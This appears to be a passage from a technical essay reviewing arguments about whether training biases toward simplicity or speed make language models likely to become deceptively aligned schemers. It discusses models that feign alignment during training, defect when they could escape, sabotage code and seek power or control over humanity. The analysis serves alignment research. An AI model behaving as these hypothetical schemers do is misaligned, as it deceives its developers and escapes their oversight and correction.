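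*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a result of this kind for neural networks and tests the connection on the Pythia language models. The researchers compressed the models by methods such as storing each weight with fewer bits or replacing large tables of weights with products of smaller ones. The estimated learning coefficient was closely related to how far they could compress a model, sometimes linearly. This makes the coefficient a more promising measure of parameter simplicity for language models than Lempel–Ziv compression of their outputs. However, it describes a whole network, and nobody has separated out the part that belongs to an objective.

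### Gradual functions and sudden defection

Networks also tend to prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. For a function of bits, one measure is average sensitivity: for each input, count the bits that would change the output if flipped, then average over all inputs. Here are some functions of seven bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 0 |
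| Output 1 only if all seven bits are 1 | 0.11 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 |
| Output whichever value most of the bits have | 2.19 |
| Output 1 if the number of ones is odd | 7 |

The corresponding idea for functions of continuous quantities is frequency. A low-frequency function rises and falls slowly, like a long wave.

Transformers share this preference. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with random weights favor low-sensitivity functions more than LSTMs, an older kind of network for text. Trained transformers also ended up with less sensitive functions than trained LSTMs. When the correct answer depended on only a few input bits, transformers learned the rule almost perfectly even if some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfit.

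Belrose and Pope think that a preference for low-frequency functions counts against scheming. A schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape, and such a change looks like a high-frequency function. They offer no measurements to support this argument.

The table suggests that the effect could be small. A function that behaves one way on 127 inputs and differently on the last has an average sensitivity of 0.11, much lower than that of a function that copies one bit. A function that never switches is even less sensitive, so the bias does work against defection, but the difference shrinks as the trigger becomes rarer. With 20 bits instead of seven, a function that behaves differently on only one input has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004.

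To predict text, a network must also change its output sharply in response to some small changes in the input. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse what comes next, and a request for French at the start of a document changes nearly every later word. Pretraining rewards a network for learning these sharp changes but not for learning to defect, so the bias could matter more for defection.

But a deceptively aligned model could pursue one goal throughout and defect only because its opportunities had changed, without a separate mechanism for defection. Someone who waits on a platform and boards when the train arrives likewise follows one plan, even though their behavior changes suddenly. How hard such behavior is for a network to learn depends on how the network represents its situation internally, so the sensitivity of its outputs is weak evidence either way.

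### How the optimizer changes the bias

Even with the same network and data, the bias can depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, an optimizer used to train DeepSeek-V4.

A network stores most of its weights in tables called matrices. The gradient for a matrix combines several directions of change. If one is ten times as strong as another, ordinary gradient descent moves ten times as far along it, while the Muon optimizer moves about equally far along each. In a simplified network without nonlinearities, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and then adds weaker ones one at a time, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once. Learning them together is faster, but it loses gradient descent's bias toward solutions built from a few strong patterns.

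Dragutinović and colleagues tested what this does to generalization. In one experiment, a network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through a shared middle layer. Every pairing of input and output used the same rule to map four numbers to their answers, but each kind of input encoded the numbers differently. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, it learned the common rule and answered correctly on the other 35. With the simplified Muon, it fit the training pairings perfectly but failed to generalize to the others. They report a similar difference for full Muon in a small transformer.

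Muon sometimes does better than SGD. In another experiment, each training image of a handwritten digit included an added pixel whose position also identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied more on the digit's shape and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, SGD relied more on the pixel, and Muon did better.

These results limit what we can infer from the earlier match between SGD and random sampling. That match also held for Adam and other variants of SGD, but Muon changes the gradient in a different way. If the small experiments carry over to base models, Muon might also make a network more likely to learn separate heuristics for different kinds of text instead of one shared process. No one has tested whether this applies to objectives.

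### Same outputs, different objectives

If a pure predictor and a deceptively aligned model give the same probabilities on every prompt used to compare them, Mingard and colleagues' method would count them as one function. Even if SGD produced that function as often as random sampling does, we would not know how often the network computing it was deceptive.

If we included prompts on which the deceptive model would defect, the two models would compute different functions, and the predictor's might be simpler because it has no exceptions. But nobody can list a language model's answers to every possible prompt, as was possible for the 128 outputs of each function in the 2025 experiments.

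The learning coefficient could in principle separate two networks with the same outputs, because it depends on how their weights produce those outputs. Weights that never affect the training loss don't add to the coefficient, so a routine for defecting that was never used in training wouldn't raise it. But training also wouldn't preserve that routine, and almost any other setting of those weights would do something else. If a model predicted well only because it was reasoning from a hidden goal, training would have to keep both the goal and the reasoning intact. Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning could take extra parameters. A base model might need few extra parameters for it, because it may already need much of the same machinery to predict people who scheme.

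One common explanation for the simplicity bias also applies poorly to goals. Many patterns in the world are simple, so a learning method that favors simple rules often predicts well. But as Carlsmith points out, there is no "true goal" for a model's goal to match, so a simple goal isn't more accurate than a complicated one. Training might still favor simple goals, either as a side effect or because they leave more parameters for other uses. This second reason depends on how many parameters a goal needs beyond those the network already uses to represent the world.

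## How many bits it takes to specify prediction or a goal about the world

Hubinger's three-part division of a model in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* amounts to a sum. If C is the number of bits that something takes to specify, then

C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimization procedure) + C(objective)

Hubinger assumes that capable models share roughly the same world model and procedure, so those terms cancel when we subtract one model's total from another's, leaving only the difference between their objectives. He doesn't expect real networks to divide this neatly, but the formula is simple enough to analyze.

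Under a simplicity prior, an objective that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as likely. If a deceptive model has the shorter objective, Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater". A modest change to training might make up 10 bits, but 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different kind of training. Hubinger thought the actual number was unclear.

### Three ways to fill in the objective

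Training could give a model its objective in three ways, which correspond to Hubinger's Christ, Luther and Pascal. It could write the goal of accurate prediction into the weights in full (Christ), give the model a pointer to that concept in its world model (Luther), or give it a long-term goal that doesn't refer to prediction, such as making paperclips (Pascal).

| Objective | What the weights must specify | What the model works out as it runs |
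|---|---|---|
| Prediction, written in full | What accurate prediction is | How this text continues |
| Pointer to prediction | Where to find that concept in the world model | What the concept involves, and how this text continues |
| Long-term goal | A goal such as paperclips, and that it extends far into the future | That predicting well serves the goal, what predicting well involves, and how this text continues |

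Hubinger compares a pointer to the way a duckling finds its mother. The duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of relying on an inborn description of her. This rule takes very little to specify and usually works, but a duckling that hatches in front of a farmer will follow the farmer. A rule that avoids such mistakes has to be longer, so the number of bits needed to specify a pointer depends on how many unusual cases it has to get right.

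The long-term goal requires the most computation but may take the fewest bits to specify, because description length counts only what is in the weights. Anything the model works out as it runs exists only in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing a text. The extra computation takes time, but a pure simplicity prior does not penalize that.

### Why prediction might be a cheap goal

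The case for deception is strongest when the training goal is complicated. Suppose developers want a model to satisfy human preferences. To encode this goal in full, the weights would have to define human preferences in terms of basic facts about the world. A pointer to those preferences would be shorter, but it would still have to distinguish what people prefer from similar things, such as what they say they prefer. A paperclip goal needs neither the definition nor the pointer. If the full definition took 10,000 bits, the pointer 60 and the paperclip goal 20, a simplicity prior would make the paperclip goal 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely as the pointer.

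Hubinger and colleagues argue that next-token prediction is an exception. Prediction is hard almost entirely because it requires knowledge of the world and of what people write about it, and every accurate model needs that knowledge whatever its goal. The goal of prediction adds only an instruction to minimize the loss, which they think should be almost trivial to encode. They conclude that prediction is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

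That is only a tie, and a thousand outcome goals of the same length would together still outweigh prediction.

The design of a language model gives prediction a further advantage. The last layer produces probabilities for the next token regardless of what happens in the earlier layers. A paperclip goal has to be encoded somewhere in the weights, but a network that converts its knowledge directly into probabilities may not need to represent the loss or the aim of reducing it. Its objective would then take no bits, though it would also be doubtful that the network had an objective.

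Carlsmith is puzzled that Hubinger considers next-token prediction error importantly simpler than "reward on the episode", meaning whatever feedback a model receives over the period that training optimizes. In pretraining the two are almost the same, because the feedback is the prediction loss. But if "get reward" takes as few bits to specify as prediction does, reinforcement learning also has a simple goal that doesn't involve deception, and prediction isn't special in offering one.

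Hubinger's talk contains a partial answer. "Reward" could mean the result of a formula or the value stored in certain transistors, and it takes bits to choose between such readings. But "loss" is ambiguous in the same way. A model could aim to give accurate probabilities, or for a low number in the training software's records, which it might one day achieve by tampering with them. Carlsmith's doubt therefore seems justified. Prediction probably takes few bits to specify as a goal, but we have little reason to think it takes far fewer than reward.

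### The cost of specifying a data source

An instruction to minimize the loss is incomplete until something determines which text the model should predict. A reader's comment on *imitation learning considered unsafe*, a 2019 forum post by the AI researcher David Krueger, gives an example. Suppose we search for the shortest program that outputs a terabyte of records of human decisions. It might be a simulation of the universe plus the location of the hard drive that holds the records. If we let this program continue, it will output whatever file comes next on the drive, which may not be more human decisions.

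Hubinger and colleagues raise a complication for their own argument. A predictor needs what they call a "camera", the mapping from the state of the world to the text. How developers collected the training text is an ordinary fact, which a deceptive model also has to know to predict well. But a predictor also needs a rule for cases that training never covered, such as a prompt that could have come from several sources, or one from a future in which nobody collects text. Many rules agree on all the training documents, so singling one out takes extra bits. Choosing one of 1,024 equally simple rules takes 10 bits.

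A predictor that considers both real and simulated sources for its data probably takes fewer bits to specify than one that considers only real sources. One short instruction lets a general inductor consider every process that could have produced its data. Limiting it to real, physical sources takes a longer instruction, which has to define which sources qualify and somehow exclude simulations, even though the computers that run them are also physical objects.

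Hubinger and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general search would come across simulated sources, even though thinking about them never improves the network's predictions in training. That lack of benefit would lead the network to ignore simulations only if it had to set aside capacity for the idea, which a sufficiently general search would not require.

### Why a general inductor might suspect a simulation

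Ordinary training documents can't show whether the data comes from the real internet or a perfect copy, but an unusual prompt can make one more probable than the other. Suppose an inductor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to being in a simulation whose operators like to stage remarkable events. The prompt then reports an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in reality and a one-in-a-hundred chance in the simulation. The inductor now assigns the simulation ten times the probability of reality, and its predictions mostly reflect what the operators would do next.

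The result depends on the simulation's initial weight, which depends on how many bits it takes to describe the simulation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the description could be short. To explain the training text by its true origin, an inductor must specify the laws of physics and the text's location in the universe, and the location alone could take many bits. But intelligent beings in another universe might suspect that such predictors exist. They could broadcast copies of likely training texts so that a predictor gives their universe more weight, then later insert false data that serves their interests. They would concentrate on texts whose predictors have influence over something valuable. "A text that such beings would broadcast" might then identify our text in fewer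 bits than its location would.

Cohen and Hutter reply that an inductor can keep this shortcut and drop the beings. If there are few influential texts, "a text from an influential place" is already a short description. With made-up numbers, and leaving out the laws of physics that every explanation needs, the comparison looks like this:

| Explanation of the training text | What it must specify | Bits |
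|---|---|---|
| Ordinary location | Where in the universe the text is | 300 |
| Influential place | What "influential" means (80 bits) and which influential text this is (100 bits) | 180 |
| Broadcasting beings | The beings and their habit of broadcasting, and which influential text this is (100 bits) | 100, plus the cost of the beings |

The beings are the simpler explanation only if specifying them takes fewer than 80 bits. Cohen and Hutter think it would take many more, because intelligence alone doesn't lead anyone to spend resources on a scheme whose success they could never check. They add that if the beings were the simplest explanation of the data, we should also believe that something similar is feeding us our own experiences.

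The argument that few bits would suffice is that the beings could evolve under simple physical laws and then work out for themselves which texts are influential, so the description wouldn't have to define "influential". A deceptive model that works out the training goal as it runs saves bits in the same way, by replacing a long description with a long computation.

A base model can't use this trick on anything like the scale of a universe, because it has a fixed number of layers and can't run the history of another world to see what its inhabitants would broadcast. Carlsmith doubts that arguments about unlimited searches over programs deserve much, if any, weight here. A real network is more likely to learn the idea of simulated data from training text about it, and the risk then depends on how much weight the network gives that idea when a prompt is strange.

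### Power-seeking as a short rule

Hubinger and colleagues worry that deception could take few bits to specify and still get around the problem of data sources. A deceptive model doesn't need to store a rule for a prompt dated 2050. It can work out which continuation would bring it the most power and write that one, which in training would be the accurate continuation. "Do whatever gets you the most power" might therefore be a compressed form of a much longer rule about where text comes from.

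A deceptive model that maximizes paperclips must also measure its success in any state of the world, including states in which most "paperclips" are simulated or too small to hold paper. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of deception depends mainly on whether the predictor's camera or the deceptive model's camera is more complex, but they don't estimate the complexity of either one. They suggest that developers could make deception less likely by collecting training data in as simple a way as possible, which would shorten the predictor's description.

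The worry about compression applies mainly to a predictor with a fixed, physical data source, the kind Hubinger and colleagues want for safety. Nothing about gradient descent favors that predictor's objective over other prediction objectives, such as those of a general inductor or a network that extends its data source in some arbitrary way. For simplicity to favor the power-seeking rule, the rule would have to be shorter than the shortest of these objectives, not just the safest. The paperclip maximizer's goal can also be vague about what counts as a paperclip, since training only requires the goal to be definite enough to make good prediction worthwhile.

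### Carlsmith's bound on the cost of a pointer

Carlsmith tried to estimate the most bits that a simpler goal could save. In one approach, he supposes that a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, so a goal that took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the network.

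Even this estimate is far too high, because a schemer also has to understand honesty. The estimate should count only the extra complexity of pursuing a concept that the network already has. Carlsmith compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi is probably harder to learn, but once a network knows both concepts, it isn't clear that pursuing wabi-sabi would take more parameters.

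Pointing to a complex concept would take more bits than pointing to a simple one if the network stored its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first. If pleasure were at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355, their positions would take 4 and 17 bits to write in binary, so pointing to wabi-sabi would take 13 more bits. Carlsmith uses the list only as an illustration, and nobody has shown that networks store concepts this way.

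Carlsmith's bound assumes less about storage. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵) that could become goals. We can label each one with a different string of 50 bits, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest goal that avoids scheming is about as easy to point to as the average concept, its pointer takes at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of a trillion, or one in 20 billion. A schemer would save at most that many parameters, even if its goal took none to specify.

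The bound limits the average number of bits, so a particular concept could take more to specify. Prediction is unlikely to be one of those concepts, because a base model does nothing else during training.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how the simplicity bias works. If simpler goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference. But under a simplicity prior, a goal that takes 50 more bits to specify gets about 10¹⁵ times less weight. Carlsmith considers the difference small partly because he doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to such a prior.

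Anyone who assumes this should also count tiny differences in loss. Over 10 trillion tokens, an extra five trillionths of a bit per token would add up to 50 bits, enough to cancel the schemer's whole advantage.

It can take very few bits to redirect a trained network. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and trained only 13 new numbers. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers through the network. After reinforcement learning on school math problems, the model's accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Each number takes 16 bits, so the change takes 208 bits in total. Larger models generally needed fewer new numbers to get most of the benefit.

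This comes closest to measuring description length given an existing world model, but it measures an improvement at math, not a new goal. The model was already good at these problems, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar ones in pretraining. The 208 bits probably brought out an ability that was already there, as a pointer would.

When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers to predict the tokens of worked solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. Next-token training needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match reinforcement learning. They argue that a reward singles out what matters for solving the problem, whereas the next-token loss makes the model learn every detail of the solutions, relevant or not. A goal may therefore have a short description that next-token training is not good at finding.

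### What a deceptive model also has to specify

A deceptive model can do well in training only if it has information about what training rewards. If its world model already contains a usable concept of accurate prediction, a predictor with the same world model can point to that concept. Suppose the pointer takes 15 bits. The deceptive model is then simpler than the predictor only if its long-term goal takes fewer than 15 bits and it can infer what training rewards without its own pointer.

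Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a model with a goal about the world would work out through ordinary planning that low loss serves that goal. A model that wants paperclips and understands how training works needs no separate instruction to care about the loss, just as someone who wants a driver's license needs no separate desire to learn what the examiner is looking for.

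This answer works best for a model whose weights contain little more than the laws of physics and which derives everything else as it runs. In terms of particles, "the next token" would take far more bits to define than "the amount of hydrogen". Real base models, by contrast, store huge numbers of facts and concepts in their weights and do a limited amount of computation for each token. They almost certainly have a ready-made concept of the next token, so a short pointer is enough to specify either prediction or a goal about the world, and a deceptive model has a much smaller advantage in simplicity.

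The decomposition also leaves out the extra parameters that, as Carlsmith suggests, a schemer may need for its reasoning about training.

Cohen and Hutter describe what those parameters would have to encode. An agent inside a network could treat the network's own computation as its entire world. It would direct some of the processing of the input text and care about nothing that happens after the network outputs its probabilities. A deceptive agent needs a much broader model of the world, in which it runs on a computer on Earth, its outputs affect how training changes its weights, and its later outputs will affect the world. They argue that an agent that had only ever helped to predict text would not need these beliefs.

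A base model may well learn from its training data how people train and use language models, but Cohen and Hutter argue that this knowledge isn't enough for an agent to choose between outputs. The agent has to compare what would happen after each possible output, including those it won't produce, and a description of the actual world contains only the one it does produce. The agent therefore needs an additional rule that connects its possible outputs to their effects, and this rule takes bits to specify.

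The number of extra bits a deceptive model would need is not given, and it might be small if the model could reuse the machinery it needs to predict people. But if the goals themselves differ by only a few tens of bits, even a few extra bits could decide the comparison.

Cohen and Hutter make another objection that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Some part of a deceptive model must predict how the text continues, and during training the deceptive agent's only useful function is to pass on this prediction. A fixed connection from the predicting part to the output would give identical results and take fewer bits to specify than an agent that always approves the prediction.

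If the agent and the predicting part are separate, this is a serious problem for the claim that deception saves bits. But if one planning process both decides to predict well and works out the prediction, there is no separate agent to replace. Hubinger's decomposition assumes something like this shared process, while Cohen and Hutter assume two parts. Nobody has observed a deceptively aligned base model that could show which assumption is more realistic.

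### Strict simplicity and strange goals

If training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith supposes for the sake of argument that this goal is to maximize hydrogen. A model trained to collect gold coins should then aim to maximize hydrogen, even if hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith doubts this prediction. People who worry about scheming usually expect a goal with some connection to training, such as collecting gold over all time.

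Concepts that matter during training may become simpler to pursue. "Threat" seems a simpler concept to people than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more to our ancestors. This would simplify prediction at least as much as any goal about the world, since no concept is more relevant to pretraining than the next token.

Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken a schemer's reason to scheme. One motive for playing along in training is to protect a goal from change, but this won't work if training is going to change that goal into a simpler one regardless. In a discussion that Carlsmith reports, Hubinger replied that a model might see some chance that the inductive bias favors a model like itself, in which case it should also make sure that its loss is low. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would believe this if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest available.

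### The simplicity of optimality

Krueger's post *imitation learning considered unsafe* describes a different way for a simplicity bias to produce dangerous goals. Much of what people write and do results from planning. A flexible model with a simplicity bias that learns to imitate people should therefore learn a planning process rather than a long list of choices, but probably not exactly the right process. People plan only so far ahead and want only so much. The model might learn a version without these limits, which would give it reason to seek resources and control. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters.

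Cohen and Hutter call this the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument" and set it out in four steps:

1. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "achieve X as a human would".
2. A model trained to imitate people will therefore find that the simplest description of some of their actions is that they achieve X optimally.
3. In similar situations, the model will pursue X optimally and not as a person would.
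4. The optimal way to achieve X typically involves taking control of humanity, so as to direct all available resources toward X.

They reject the second and third steps because a predictor has to account for all of its training data. People make mistakes, get tired, and stop when a result is good enough. Suppose that describing people as perfect planners saves 1,000 bits but adds 0.1 bits of loss for each decision in the text. The added loss cancels the saving after 10,000 decisions, and pretraining text contains far more than that.

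People do act optimally in some situations. Most adults play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a record of their games can't distinguish a human player from an ideal one. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model that treats people as human in most situations and as ideal planners in a few would need a longer description, because listing the exceptions takes bits.

They also think the argument uses two different ideas of competence. Someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper may seem close to optimal. But if the optimal way to write a paper starts with taking over the world to make sure nothing goes wrong, no person has ever come close to optimal, and no text records anyone doing it successfully.

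In a weaker version of the argument, the two kinds of planner are merely similar, so a network might learn the wrong one by accident. Cohen and Hutter reply that if a small change to the network would improve its predictions, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change. This is convincing where the difference affects the training text, but less so for limits that seldom affect what people write, such as limits on what a person would do with powers that nobody has ever had. The loss depends little on those cases, so training could favor a shorter description that omits the limits.

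Even then, the unlimited planner would be part of how the model predicts people. In reply to a related argument, Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and an account of what those actions would do. It returns a plan, which has no effect until something carries it out. When a base model predicts a character, all three inputs describe the character's situation, not the network's. An overly simple model of human planning could therefore make the characters more ruthless than real people without giving the network its own objective about outcomes in the world. The characters' plans would still be dangerous if someone acted on them.

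## What a preference for fast computation adds

A deceptive model may have a short description, but it needs extra computation, which a simplicity prior doesn't measure. For example, a model that predicts text in order to make paperclips has to reason from that goal to predicting the next token, while a model that simply aims to predict text can skip that step. If training also favors programs that finish quickly, that could shift the comparison toward the second model.

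### Levin's measure and the speed prior

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version of Kolmogorov complexity that takes running time into account. The measure, usually written Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(steps p takes)], over all programs p that print x

Doubling the running time adds only one bit to a program's score, so the penalty is mild. Suppose a 1,000-bit program stores an answer and prints it in 1,000 steps, while a 900-bit program finds the same answer by a search that takes 2⁶⁰ steps. Their scores are about 1,010 and 960, and the lower score is favored, so the search ranks first. On a computer that executes a billion steps a second, the search takes about 37 years, while printing the stored answer takes a microsecond.

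The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first speed prior in 2002. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) starts from the postulate that the data no method can compute within t steps should have a total probability of at most about 1/t. The prior then follows from a procedure in which a computer writes its own program by tossing coins, starting with a budget of one step. When it exceeds the budget, it tosses a coin and doubles the budget on heads or stops for good on tails. When it needs another bit of program, it tosses a coin for that bit and halves the budget. The speed prior of a text is the probability that the computer's output begins with that text.

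For a 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps, ten tosses must give the right bits, ten must come up heads to make up for the halvings, and ten more must come up heads to raise the budget to 1,024. The probability is about 2⁻³⁰. Each bit of length therefore costs two bits of probability, and each doubling of time costs one. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved this in general and proposed a variant that charges for length only once:

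Schmidhuber's prior: S(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2 · length of p) / (steps p takes)

The variant: S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes)

Both sums run over the programs that print x, and the first formula holds up to a constant factor. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another can take about a thousand times as long and still have the same weight under the variant, or about a million times as long under Schmidhuber's prior.

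Filan and colleagues also showed that the variant predicts well whenever a reasonably fast program can compute the true probabilities. Over n symbols, it makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than a predictor that knows those probabilities, so the excess per symbol shrinks toward zero. Their comparable result for Schmidhuber's prior covers only sequences without randomness, which excludes ordinary text. A real network could at best approximate either prior, because computing one takes far too long.

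These formulas give little protection against deception. If reasoning about a distant goal adds 1% to the processing time of each token, it adds 1% to the total time, so the penalty is log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits, regardless of the text's length.

### The reasoning that a distant goal requires

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer does. It has to conclude that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to check whether it is time to stop cooperating. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and must then avoid getting caught.

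A base model in pretraining has little to sabotage, but the other two kinds of reasoning remain. Carlsmith expects a capable model could easily see why it should do well in training, but checking for a real opportunity could be hard. He compares the model to someone who wants to steal in a country where the police watch everyone and constantly set traps. Ordinary pretraining text contains no such traps, so a base model might only have to notice that a prompt could not be a training document, though it would have to keep checking for this.

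To estimate how much computation scheming adds, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the model takes 10 of those steps to decide to cooperate before starting its task, the decision takes up about 0.1% of the computation. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal would save at most about 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith concludes that scheming probably loses more in speed than it gains in simplicity.

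The two percentages measure different things, and nobody knows how much extra computation would affect gradient descent as much as one extra parameter. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and says that both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training. The 0.1% estimate also assumes that the model repeats the decision for every input. Carlsmith points out that if the model stored the conclusion in its weights instead, training could discard the goal that led to it, leaving an ordinary predictor.

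Carlsmith also describes a more speculative disadvantage. Imagine two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for a distant payment that will buy paperclips. The first will probably be better at it, because his tastes and habits concern bricks directly. Similarly, a network with many habits tuned to text might predict better than one that predicts text for the sake of another goal. Carlsmith puts little weight on this argument, because people get bored and discount the future, and a network might not.

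### A penalty on time and a limit on time

Whether speed matters depends heavily on whether training charges a little for each extra step or simply sets a maximum. Here are two invented programs that predict equally well when they have time to finish:

| | Direct predictor | Paperclip predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,010 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Steps per token | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Length plus log₂ of the steps | About 1,020 | About 1,011 |
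| With a limit of 1,000 steps | Finishes | Does not finish |
| With a limit of 2,000 steps | Finishes with 1,000 steps to spare | Finishes with none to spare |

The paperclip predictor takes twice as long as the direct predictor, which adds only one bit under the logarithmic penalty, and its description is ten bits shorter. It therefore gets about 500 times the direct predictor's weight. A limit of 1,000 steps rules it out completely. With a limit of 2,000 steps, both programs fit, but the direct predictor can use its spare steps to improve its predictions.

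A standard transformer resembles the case with a limit on computation. Every token passes through the same layers in the same order, so the network does as much work to predict a comma as to predict the answer to a sum. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger likewise describes speed in machine learning as traditionally "more of a hard cap than a soft bias". Training does not reward a network for leaving layers idle, so extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if it raises the loss by using capacity that would have improved the prediction.

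If a 100-layer network uses five layers to reason about paperclips before it can start work on the text, 95 layers remain for the text. The network will predict worse if the prediction needs all 100 layers, but not if it needs only 80. The network might instead reason about paperclips in one part of each layer while another part works on the text. That reasoning would then take up some of the network's width, but it would not delay the prediction.

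A transformer can also reuse some of its earlier work. While it processes one token, its eleventh layer can read what the tenth layer computed for previous tokens, so the network doesn't have to repeat its reasoning about paperclips for every token. But even on later tokens, the first ten layers can't read a conclusion that the tenth layer produced.

Written reasoning loosens this limit. Each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a conclusion from the last layer can become the starting point for more computation. A 100-layer network that writes 500 tokens of reasoning can perform up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence.

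In ordinary pretraining, the network reads only the training document, so it can't leave itself notes. It can do so once it writes its own text, as it does in reinforcement learning and in use. Hubinger suggests that if training then rewarded short reasoning, this would discourage the model from thinking about a distant goal on easy inputs. The model might still deceive on inputs that require long reasoning anyway.

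### Whether the smallest circuit could pursue a goal

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether strong enough pressure for efficiency would rule out hidden goals altogether. Specifically, he asked whether the smallest circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that predicts something to a given accuracy could contain a "daemon", a process that predicts well only because this serves some other goal.

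Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well could not contain a daemon, for much the same reason Cohen and Hutter give for doubting that deception saves bits. If a daemon always decides to predict well, a smaller circuit could have that decision built in. The gates that do the predicting should already form such a circuit inside the larger one.

This intuition is hard to prove because the gates may not separate so neatly. A daemon could scramble its computation, as encryption scrambles a message, so that no efficient method could extract the useful part. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof could not give an efficient way to build it.

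*Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which Hubinger wrote in 2019, argues for the opposite answer by considering tasks that themselves require learning, such as labeling a picture on the basis of a few labeled examples. The argument has three steps:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit searches for a program that does well on the given examples and then runs that program.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive program.
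3. Combine all the tasks into one large task. The smallest circuit for it is the same circuit, so on some inputs it will run a deceptive program.

The requirement to be small applies to the circuit that searches, not to the programs it finds. A quick search may well select a slow program with a short description. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* presents this as the main rebuttal to the hope that a sharp penalty on computation time would "squeeze out" deceptive reasoning.

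Readers objected to the first step. One commenter asked why efficiency, if it removes unnecessary reasoning, wouldn't also replace the search with built-in results. Hubinger replied that a table of results grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. The commenter accepted that a table would fail for an unlimited set of tasks but still expected good direct heuristics to be faster than a search.

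Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no facts about deception. It would work for any property a circuit might have on some input, and shows only that a question about a set of tasks is equivalent to a question about one combined task. The case for deception therefore depends entirely on the first two steps, which Hubinger made plausible but did not prove.

The first step is somewhat relevant to base models because they learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. But a transformer has to learn them within its fixed number of layers, which leaves much less room for a search through programs sophisticated enough to scheme.

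Christiano didn't think the original question mattered much for practical training, since almost all realistic learning methods have a strong bias toward simplicity. One source of this bias is weight sharing. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, which shortens its description, but a circuit would need a separate copy of the gates for each token. The smallest circuit and the network with the shortest description could therefore be very different.

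### Storing a conclusion or working it out again

The AI researcher Yonadav Shavit tried to combine the two biases in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), which compares three sketches of a program:

| Program | What it stores | What it does each time it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | How to find the current training objective, or a close proxy | Pursues that objective |
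| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Works out that it must do well in training, works out what training rewards, then pursues that |
| Fast deceptive | How to find the training objective, a different goal, and a test for whether training is over | Runs the test, then pursues one of the two |

The fast deceptive program is longer than the honest one because it has to store the test and the second goal, and slightly slower because it has to run the test. Shavit concludes that neither a simplicity bias nor a speed bias would favor it. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so which of the two is favored depends on how much weight length gets relative to speed.

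Training in effect selects for either storing a useful fact or working it out every time. Shavit expects storage to be more efficient because finding a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates first. Chess programs offer some support, since a few years of better heuristics, which programmers store in the code, can improve play as much as an exponential increase in computing power. Shavit describes the intuition as vague and invites others to measure how much computation a given amount of storage saves.

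Shavit's conclusion often fails under the formal speed priors. If storing a pointer to accurate prediction takes 15 bits, the variant by Filan and colleagues favors storing it only when working out the same information would make the program more than 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times slower. Shavit's conclusion requires a much harsher penalty on time, such as a tight limit on the number of steps.

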